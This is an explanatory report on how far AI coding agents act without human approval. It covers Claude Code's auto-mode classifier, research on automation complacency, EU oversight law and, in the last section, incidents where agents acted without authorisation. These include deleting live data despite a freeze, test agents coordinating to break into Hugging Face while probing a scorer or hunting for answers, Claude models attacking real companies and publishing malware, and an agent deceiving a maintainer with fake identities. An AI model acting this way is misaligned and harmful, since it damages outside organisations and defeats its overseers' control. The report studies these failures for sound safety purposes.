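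Whether a model can handle a task also depends on how much failure people will accept. A 50% success rate may be good enough for a programmer who can test the result and throw it away if it fails, but it would be useless for paying suppliers. The organisations that stop their agents after ten steps and the programmers who let theirs run for an hour may both be acting sensibly.

### How automated checks became the default

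Claude Code originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), this default was deliberately cautious, but it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of the requests and over time paid less attention to what they were approving. Engineers call this approval fatigue. Users who wanted fewer requests could set up a sandbox, which took work to maintain, or turn on a setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions".

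In March 2026 the company introduced an alternative called auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. It blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, the agent can look for a safer method or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

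Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions from 14 August. An update on 22 October extended it to most other Claude apps on those plans from the following week. Claude Code's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code. Users can still choose other modes, including the following.

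| Mode | What Claude Code may do without asking a person |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the project and take a few other actions |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands, such as copying |
| Auto | Almost everything, unless the classifier blocks it |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no classifier |

Changing the default from manual to auto moved most actions from level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where a person must approve, to about level 7. This change did not require a different model.

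Anthropic justified the change partly by pointing to how people used the old system. By August, users were approving 97% of requests, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. The company also cited its own experiment, in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably for harmless commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. This suggests they paid more attention to plans, although they may have rejected many for reasons unrelated to safety.

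The new default removes a check for people who used to read every request carefully, but adds one for people who switch to it from bypass mode. For people who approved requests without reading them, its effect depends almost entirely on how good the classifier is.

### The gains companies report

Anthropic says that among business customers who had adopted auto mode, people who used it submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes to a project). Anthropic presents this as an increase in output, but the figure only compares users with each other.

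Suppose busy programmers submit ten pull requests a week and others submit five, whatever mode they use. Auto mode's users average 8.75 a week if 75% of them are busy, and other programmers average 7 if 40% of them are busy. Auto mode's users then submit 25% more, even though the mode has no effect. The real effect could be larger or smaller than 25%, and pull request counts don't measure the quality of the changes.

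In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) claims that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Some of that gain is automatic, since each approval request removed is one fewer interruption. The article also describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning.

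Even these satisfied customers kept some decisions for themselves. The same engineer checks the agent's reviews of other people's code before they go out. An engineer at the software company Gusto approves each of the agent's actions by hand when working on systems that Gusto's customers depend on. At Garner Health, a manager configured auto mode so that it can't approve messages to other people. Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

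OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. Before then, users chose between frequent approval requests and a Full Access mode with none. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, in which a separate agent reviews any action that would cross the sandbox boundary. The paper reports that Codex then stops for human approval about 200 times less often. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review, and the reviewing agent refused seven of them.

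OpenAI's approach changes who approves exceptions to an agent's operating limits, but not the limits themselves. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent stays in the same sandbox, with the same restrictions on files and network access.

Companies that sell agents benefit when people use them more, so independent evidence would be valuable, but there is little of it. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't measure whether any harm resulted, but its results fit the companies' claim that people pay less attention to what an agent does than to what it produces.

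### A design choice under commercial pressure

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, argues that an agent's autonomy is for developers to decide, not an inevitable result of greater capability. Claude Code's new defaults support this in one respect, because Anthropic changed how much the agent does alone by changing a setting.

It is less clear that developers could keep strict approvals in place. Many users had already turned them off, and a company that insisted on them might lose those users to a competitor. Long tasks add to the pressure to drop approvals, much as Carlsmith predicted.

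But commercial pressure can also limit autonomy. The organisations that Pan and colleagues studied restricted their agents because mistakes would lose them money or trust. The pressure to remove approvals is strongest where the work is fast and easy to check, as in programming, and weaker where an error might go unnoticed for weeks. If agents become more reliable, or merely appear to, organisations may loosen these restrictions.

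A developer's choice also only partly determines an agent's autonomy. According to Anthropic, the model, the user and the product together produce it. The model may stop to ask a question, the product sets the default, and in Claude Code the user can change modes with a keystroke.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to make the choice more deliberate. A developer would give an independent body a working agent and evidence that it never acts above a certain level of autonomy. The body would run its own tests, then issue a certificate for that agent in a particular setting. The developer would have to renew the certificate if it changed the model or gave the agent a new tool.

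The tests would measure how much human help the agent needs. The agent first attempts its tasks alone. If it fails, a person begins by granting approvals, then gives advice, and becomes more involved each round until the agent reaches the required success rate. The result is the least supervision the agent needs to succeed, which isn't necessarily how much it will get.

Certifying a product like Claude Code would be awkward for the same reason. A certificate for the default mode would be of little use in judging the risk for people who switch to bypass mode, while one for the most permissive mode would make every user appear to be taking the same risk. Testing would also be expensive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that thorough tests cost more than most organisations using agents can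 afford.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a less rigid approach, in which developers require human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible each action is, and relax these requirements only after an agent has performed reliably. Anthropic tested auto mode for months, partly with outside evaluators, before making it the default. But the company decided which results would be good enough, and it stood to gain from the change.

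## Can a human overseer keep an autonomous system safe?

An approval point protects people only if the person reviewing the action notices that it is dangerous and knows what to do about it. Psychologists and engineers have long doubted that anyone can do this reliably for a machine that is nearly always right. Accident reports and experiments mostly support their doubts, although people do much worse at some kinds of oversight than at others.

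### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem. It is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where computers had taken over routine control. Designers often automated a job because they thought human operators were unreliable, but they still left the operators whatever they could not work out how to automate, along with the duty to watch the computer and take over if it failed.

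Taking over from a computer requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new temperature with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of watching a computer do this, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

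Operators also lose their knowledge of a process when they stop running it by hand. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a computer within seconds has no time for this. She also suspected that automated plants worked as well as they did because their operators had once run them by hand, which the next generation of operators would never have done.

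Watching the system is no easier, since experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault. If a pipe slowly leaks, for example, the controller may keep opening a valve to make up the loss, and the flow will look normal until the valve is fully open.

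Bainbridge's most basic objection is that the human overseer has "an impossible task". A plant installs a computer because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, so the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

She suggested that plants could keep their automation and have operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where stopping is simple and cheap, she thought the system should shut itself down without waiting for anyone. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Her paper draws on other people's studies and on examples, so it gives good reasons to expect trouble but doesn't measure how much.

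### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer matched, and the autopilot disconnected. Four minutes and 23 seconds later, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, and all 228 people on board died.

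The original fault was brief, with a false speed showing on the left-hand display for 29 seconds and on the right-hand one for at most 61 seconds. The pilots had a procedure for this, which involved setting a suitable pitch and thrust, but neither called for it. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. Within a minute of the disconnection it was beyond the limits of safe flight, and it then stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

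Bainbridge would have predicted much of this. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, and they could not learn on ordinary flights because the autopilot flew the aircraft at that height. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. The autopilot then disconnected, and they had to fly by hand in turbulence, at night, with false instrument readings.

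The pilots lacked practice, but the equipment also misled them. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot reacted to the warning by pulling the nose back up, which silenced it. At times, a display that shows pilots which way to steer also directed him upwards.

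A sudden handover does not always end badly, as other crews had lost their speed readings in the same way without crashing. The airline, Airbus and the regulators credited the procedure for lost speed readings and took its existence as a sign that the risk was under control. But investigators found that these crews had repeatedly failed to apply it, although their aircraft had not strayed far from their paths.

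BEA recommended that European regulators require regular practice in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. Such practice is sensible, but it can't cover every fault. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) define an "irony" as a solution that makes a problem worse, and they include training and procedures as well as automation. The unreliable-airspeed procedure fits this definition fairly well, because it reassured the people who might otherwise have examined more closely what crews actually did.

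### The safety driver in Tempe

The safety driver in Uber's test car had a simpler job than the Air France crew. She had to watch the road and brake or steer if the software made a mistake. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that she spent long periods looking down towards her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on it. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

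She would have had time to stop. The software first detected the pedestrian when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 45 mph. At that speed, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes as hard as in the earlier example of the lorry needs about 56 metres to stop. She could have noticed the pedestrian more than two seconds after the software did and still stopped in time. The investigators also concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

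Uber's engineers relied on the driver when they restricted the software's emergency braking. The software waited one second before braking hard, partly to let her take control. If a collision was unavoidable by then, the software would not brake at full force just to soften the impact.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It described such long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to check a system less when it is usually right. It also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly when it had the means to do better. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune, the company had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. Its cars had covered this route about 50,000 times, so a driver had little reason to expect an emergency on any one trip.

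The crash is weaker evidence for Bainbridge's claim about vigilance. The car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes, and the driver was watching a video instead of trying to pay attention. A more conscientious driver might have saved the pedestrian. But a company that tests cars for thousands of hours needs every driver to be conscientious on every trip, and Uber had done little to make sure of that.

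### Experiments on complacency

We can't learn from accidents how often overseers succeed, because nobody investigates crashes that alert drivers prevented. Experimenters can measure this by planting faults and counting how many the overseers catch.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the best-known experiment. Volunteers in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel while an automatic system dealt with faults on the engine gauges. They were supposed to step in when it missed one. They caught only about a third of the faults it missed when its reliability stayed the same, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept switching between high and low. When they had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they caught nearly all of them.

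Complacency in this experiment looks more like a way of dividing attention than like laziness. People with several tasks spend less time on the one that seems to be running well without them. This is usually efficient, but it fails in the cases the overseer is there to catch. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice did not remove it.

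In a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found the trade-off one would expect: more automation made normal work better and failures worse. The losses during failures were most evident once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, which is roughly where a tool becomes an agent.

But Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the trade-off when they studied professional operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear plant's control room (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested how operators cope when automation fails. Many of the laboratory experiments used people with brief training on artificial tasks, so skilled crews in a well-designed control room may suffer much less from the trade-off, though nobody has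 a reliable estimate of how much less.

### What 1,053 testers approved

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of people approving an AI agent's actions, to support the change in Claude Code's default setting. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which the agent repeatedly asked for permission to run commands. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

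Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused their command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed six that testers had refused. From these figures, we can calculate how many such commands would get through if an agent proposed 1,000.

| Who reviews the commands | Stopped | Allowed through |
|---|---|---|
| Testers, early in a session | about 170 | about 830 |
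| Testers, after 50 or more requests | about 50 | about 950 |
| Testers, average | 136 | 864 |
| Automated check | 890 | 110 |
| Both, where either can refuse | 896 | 104 |

Adding a person to the automated check would stop only about six more commands in every 1,000. Inattention alone doesn't explain why the number is so low. If the testers had spotted the 116 commands that the check missed at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have caught about 16, but they caught only six. Whatever made a command hard for the check to recognise probably made it hard for people too, and a second reviewer helps most when they notice what the first one misses.

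The decline over a session fits the research on complacency, though it may not be entirely due to fatigue. Testers who got through more than 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the beginning.

The experiment has several limits. Anthropic commissioned it and sells the product that did well in it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. A programmer whose own work was at stake would probably refuse more often, perhaps much more. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, although they did not know what the study was measuring. The result also depends on which dangerous commands the researchers chose.

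A more important gap is that Anthropic gives the rate at which people and the check missed dangerous commands, but not how often either refused harmless ones in the experiment. Both rates matter in deciding who should do the job, as in the example of the chemical plant's pump. A check that blocked every command would stop all 1,000 dangerous ones, but it would be useless because it would block the harmless ones too.

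Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use when it looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own setting and may have used the two settings for different work. An AI model also graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions.

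Human approval would be a weak safeguard by itself even if its true success rate were several times what this experiment found. A reviewer who stopped half of all dangerous commands would still let the other half through.

### Approving steps and approving plans

Claude Code's users seem to judge its plans more carefully than its requests for single actions, refusing 39% of plans but only 3% of those requests. They see far fewer plans, and they can check a plan, which is written in ordinary language, against what they wanted done. To judge a request to run a command, they have to work out what an unfamiliar line of code would do, often after many other requests that day. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point avoided such requests, either by switching off approvals or by telling Claude Code not to ask again about a certain type of command.

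The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans, because nobody planted any to see whether users would refuse them. A plan also leaves out what the agent decides later. Anthropic reports that Claude, working for one of its staff, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automated check stopped this. A plan would not have mentioned the public site, because Claude thought of it only after the upload failed. Approving plans is therefore a good way to catch misunderstandings about the task, but it is poorly suited to catching bad improvisations partway through. It works best alongside firm operating limits, or with approval for the few kinds of action that can't be undone.

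### How agents may wear down their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that the problem gets worse with time. Bainbridge's operators lost their skills because they had too little to do. Someone who supervises an AI agent also has too much to read, because the agent produces plans, commands, explanations and files faster than anyone can review them. The supervisor has to judge all this while trying to do their own work. They start taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Meanwhile, they practise the underlying work less and become worse at judging it.

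The paper also describes a possible feedback loop that has no counterpart in a chemical plant. Developers often train models on people's approval. Suppose a tired user approves a short, confident summary but sends back a long one that lists several doubts. If the developer treats the approval as a sign of good work, training will push the agent towards short, confident summaries, which are easier to approve without thought, even if nobody intends this.

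The argument is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. Research on automation supports the claim about attention well. The claim that AI use damages people's skills relies more on users' own accounts and on recent studies, including an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call it "potential".

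They propose many remedies. Overseers could write down their own view before seeing an agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't anchor their judgement. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, to reduce interruptions. Employers could require breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also choose overseers who gain nothing from approving, and stop judging them on how much they review.

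Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. A miss could lead to a break or more training. Bainbridge had considered something similar and warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it. That distrust should be less likely if overseers know that some errors are planted and learn straight afterwards which ones. The tests would still take time, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi admit that employers could misuse the monitoring to rate staff.

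They also answer three opposing views, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives its users results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a long sequence. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often, which may be a better use of their attention.

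Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi partly agree that clearer explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that people rarely study explanations in detail, and that a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. Better displays also don't help a person who has been approving requests for five hours.

The third is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on human approval can't be relied on to produce them if the humans have stopped paying attention. That seems right for now. Anthropic's experiment, in which a person added very little to an automated check, is harder for them to answer. They accept automated checks as a supplement where no judgement is needed. But if machines become better at judgement too, reviewing an agent's commands will add little, and the main reason to keep a person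 may be to decide what the agent should be doing.

Few of these remedies have been tested on people who supervise AI agents. Some also have a commercial drawback, because there is early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too heavily on AI.

### What the law asks of overseers

Lawmakers have mostly treated a human overseer as a safeguard in itself. At the time of the Tempe crash, Arizona required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare in writing that the cars could bring themselves to a safe state if the software failed. Companies with a person in the car were exempt, so Uber never submitted a declaration.

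Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. "High-risk" covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so a coding agent doing ordinary programming would usually fall outside the rule.

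Article 14 addresses the problem Bainbridge described, but being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that even experts become complacent, a trained and well-informed overseer could meet every requirement and still miss a serious error. A regulator could instead require a result, such as overseers catching a certain share of planted errors. That would be harder to write into law, but a company could not satisfy it just by assigning someone to watch a screen.

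These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The delay gives companies time to test whether their overseers can do what the law will require, although they are not obliged to do so.

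Another question is whom to hold responsible. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that regulation usually assumes that the people it holds responsible know the risks of what they do and can control them. But the developer of an AI agent doesn't know how customers will use it, and customers may never hear about the weaknesses the developer knows of. A bank employee who approves an agent's payments may then be blamed for a flaw that only the developer could have found. Reed and colleagues would still hold the bank mainly responsible but extend some responsibility to the companies that built and adapted the agent.

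### Earning autonomy by degrees

The 2026 Singapore Consensus would let developers relax their approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, an approach often called graduated autonomy. The research on complacency supports focusing people's attention in this way on actions that are risky or hard to reverse.

It is hard to show that an agent is reliable. If it completes n actions without a serious error, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below 3/n, provided that future work resembles past work. After 300 actions without a serious error, the rate could still be 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such actions. An update to the model could make the old record irrelevant.

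The record also depends on someone noticing the errors. Say an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and its overseer is as attentive as the average tester in Anthropic's experiment. The overseer will refuse about three of the dangerous actions, and the log will include only those. Some of the other 17 will be discovered through the damage they do, but a leaked password may go unnoticed for months. Airlines and regulators made a similar mistake before flight 447, when they judged a safeguard by the absence of accidents. A developer could get a better estimate by having specialists examine a random sample of the agent's past actions at their own pace.

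Success would also bring back Bainbridge's problem. As an agent earns more freedom, its overseers make fewer decisions and get less practice, and the decisions left to them are the hardest.

### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Some researchers would limit a system's autonomy however reliable it had proved. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and Ghosh, with Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli, argue that the risk to people grows with each piece of control that a user gives up. They oppose building agents that can write and run their own code without limits that people have set beforehand, and favour agents that leave some control with a person. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People found the error by checking other warning systems.

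The example supports human judgement in a case where the people responsible had independent evidence, a few minutes to think and strong reasons to be careful. Someone approving an agent's fortieth command has none of these. Requiring human approval may give little protection if people let through most of the dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did. It could even do harm if developers rely on the approver and leave out other safeguards, as Uber's engineers did.

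Another objection is that giving people more control does not always make a system safer. Auto GCAS saves pilots because it acts without waiting for them. Mitchell and her co-authors could answer that it is not fully autonomous in their sense, since it can perform only one manoeuvre, which its designers chose. A coding agent in a sandbox is not fully autonomous in that sense either. Their proposal therefore forbids less than its title suggests, and many agents now in use could comply with it if their operating limits held.

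Feng and colleagues' certificates and the Singapore Consensus both imply a different answer, that developers may grant more autonomy once they have enough evidence that it is safe. This would be the better policy if the evidence were good and developers could recover from mistakes. It is much less attractive for an agent whose first serious error could be a disaster, because no safe series of trials could reveal the danger in time.

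Some failures in a nuclear reactor develop within seconds, too fast for any operator, so Bainbridge argued that the automatic response has to be reliable, whatever it costs. If engineers can't make it reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the plant. Applied to AI agents, her rule would allow a great deal of unsupervised work on tasks where people can undo the damage. It would rule out giving an agent the power to cause irreversible harm faster than a person could react, unless its developers had something better than a human overseer to prevent it.

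## What have AI agents done without authorisation?

Bainbridge's rule depends on operating limits that hold. In five cases between July 2025 and July 2026, the limits on AI agents either failed or were only written instructions to the agents. Two cases happened during ordinary work. The other three happened during tests of hacking ability, in which testers told agents to attack a practice target and some agents attacked real organisations.

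### Two deletions

Replit's service lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application around a database of business contacts. According to a press article reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, after nine days of working with the agent he declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent should change nothing. He came back to find that it had erased the database. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* records this as the loss of live data, not a test copy. SFist (2025) adds that the agent had been told to show him every change before making it.

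The harm was smaller than it first looked. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database to an earlier state, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had "panicked", which many news reports repeated. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain an action produces a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Replit's repairs are better evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that the company began separating development databases from live ones and promised to make future code freezes binding. These changes suggest that the agent could previously alter live data at any time, and that nothing prevented it from ignoring the freeze.

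The second deletion happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety as a director of alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she described on X how she had connected OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to her email. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting emails anyway. She tried to stop it by sending messages from her phone, but that didn't work, and she had to run to the computer.

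Yue believed the agent had lost her instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a long job grows too large, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and she thought the summary had left the instruction out. If so, the approval point disappeared without anyone removing it. An email account that let the agent read and label messages but not delete them would still have protected her messages.

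### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. Each task identifies a security flaw in a program, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each worked on a computer that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet and the other agents, but could get software from a shared internal service. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with cyberattacks. About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on a research model that the company did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the released GPT-5.6 Sol.

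*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main independent account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The researchers found that on 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on the shared service, where other agents found it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. The agents divided up the work, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments.

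On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents got into the company's systems. About 700 took part. In its technical report, OpenAI says that they obtained more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Agents then attacked OpenAI's own research systems and had gained control of part of them by 19 July, though OpenAI says that no customer data were affected.

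OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on duty traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. In early July, the agents' activity took down the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed warnings.

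Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

One safeguard, the software OpenAI uses to monitor the reasoning its models write out as they work, was not running during these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI makes this claim in hindsight. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff who received one on 27 June let the run continue.

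### What the agents were looking for

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI's account in August also describes looking up solutions as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were instead looking for information about how the test was scored.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without using the named flaws. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They thought they had to make their answers look honestly earned, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed without the attack.

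To test this reading, the investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It judged that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Their reading is better supported, but many agents seem to have been looking for answers too.

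The three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read most of them. They warn that its summaries may be too favourable to the agents, or may make them seem better coordinated than they were.

### Real companies mistaken for simulated ones

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

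The agents again had to find a flag by breaking into a fictional company's computers. They were told that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but they were given no limits on where they could look. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

In four of the runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, attacked the real company instead, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. In two of them, it wrote that the real company must be part of the exercise.

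Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to gain further access. Early on, the model had noted in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

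The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the test.

Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not reached the third when it published. The earliest incident dated from April. Nobody had properly checked whether the test machines could reach the internet, and nobody monitored the runs as they happened. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This seems fair for the model that stopped, but it is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking its target despite having evidence that it was real.

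### Fake identities and a real software project

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on practice networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, then used several fake identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

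AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access so they could download tools, had switched off the developers' filters, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped every run within an hour. By then the activity had gone on for about three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself.

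### Four explanations

An agent may act without authorisation because it has lost or misread an instruction. It may have more permissions than its task requires, so a mistake does real damage. It may recognise a rule and break it to complete the task. Test conditions may also produce behaviour that would be rare elsewhere. Most of the cases involve more than one of these factors.

| Case | Forgotten or ambiguous instruction | Excessive permissions | Forbidden means | Test conditions |
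|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Possible; cause unknown | Yes, over live data | No clear sign | No |
| Yue's emails | Probably | Yes, to delete | No clear sign | No |
| Hugging Face | No | In part, through the shared service | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's tests | Yes, a false statement about internet access | Yes, by mistake | In the Opus 4.7 runs | Yes |
| AISI's tests | In part; no explicit limits | Yes, on purpose | Yes, deception | Yes |

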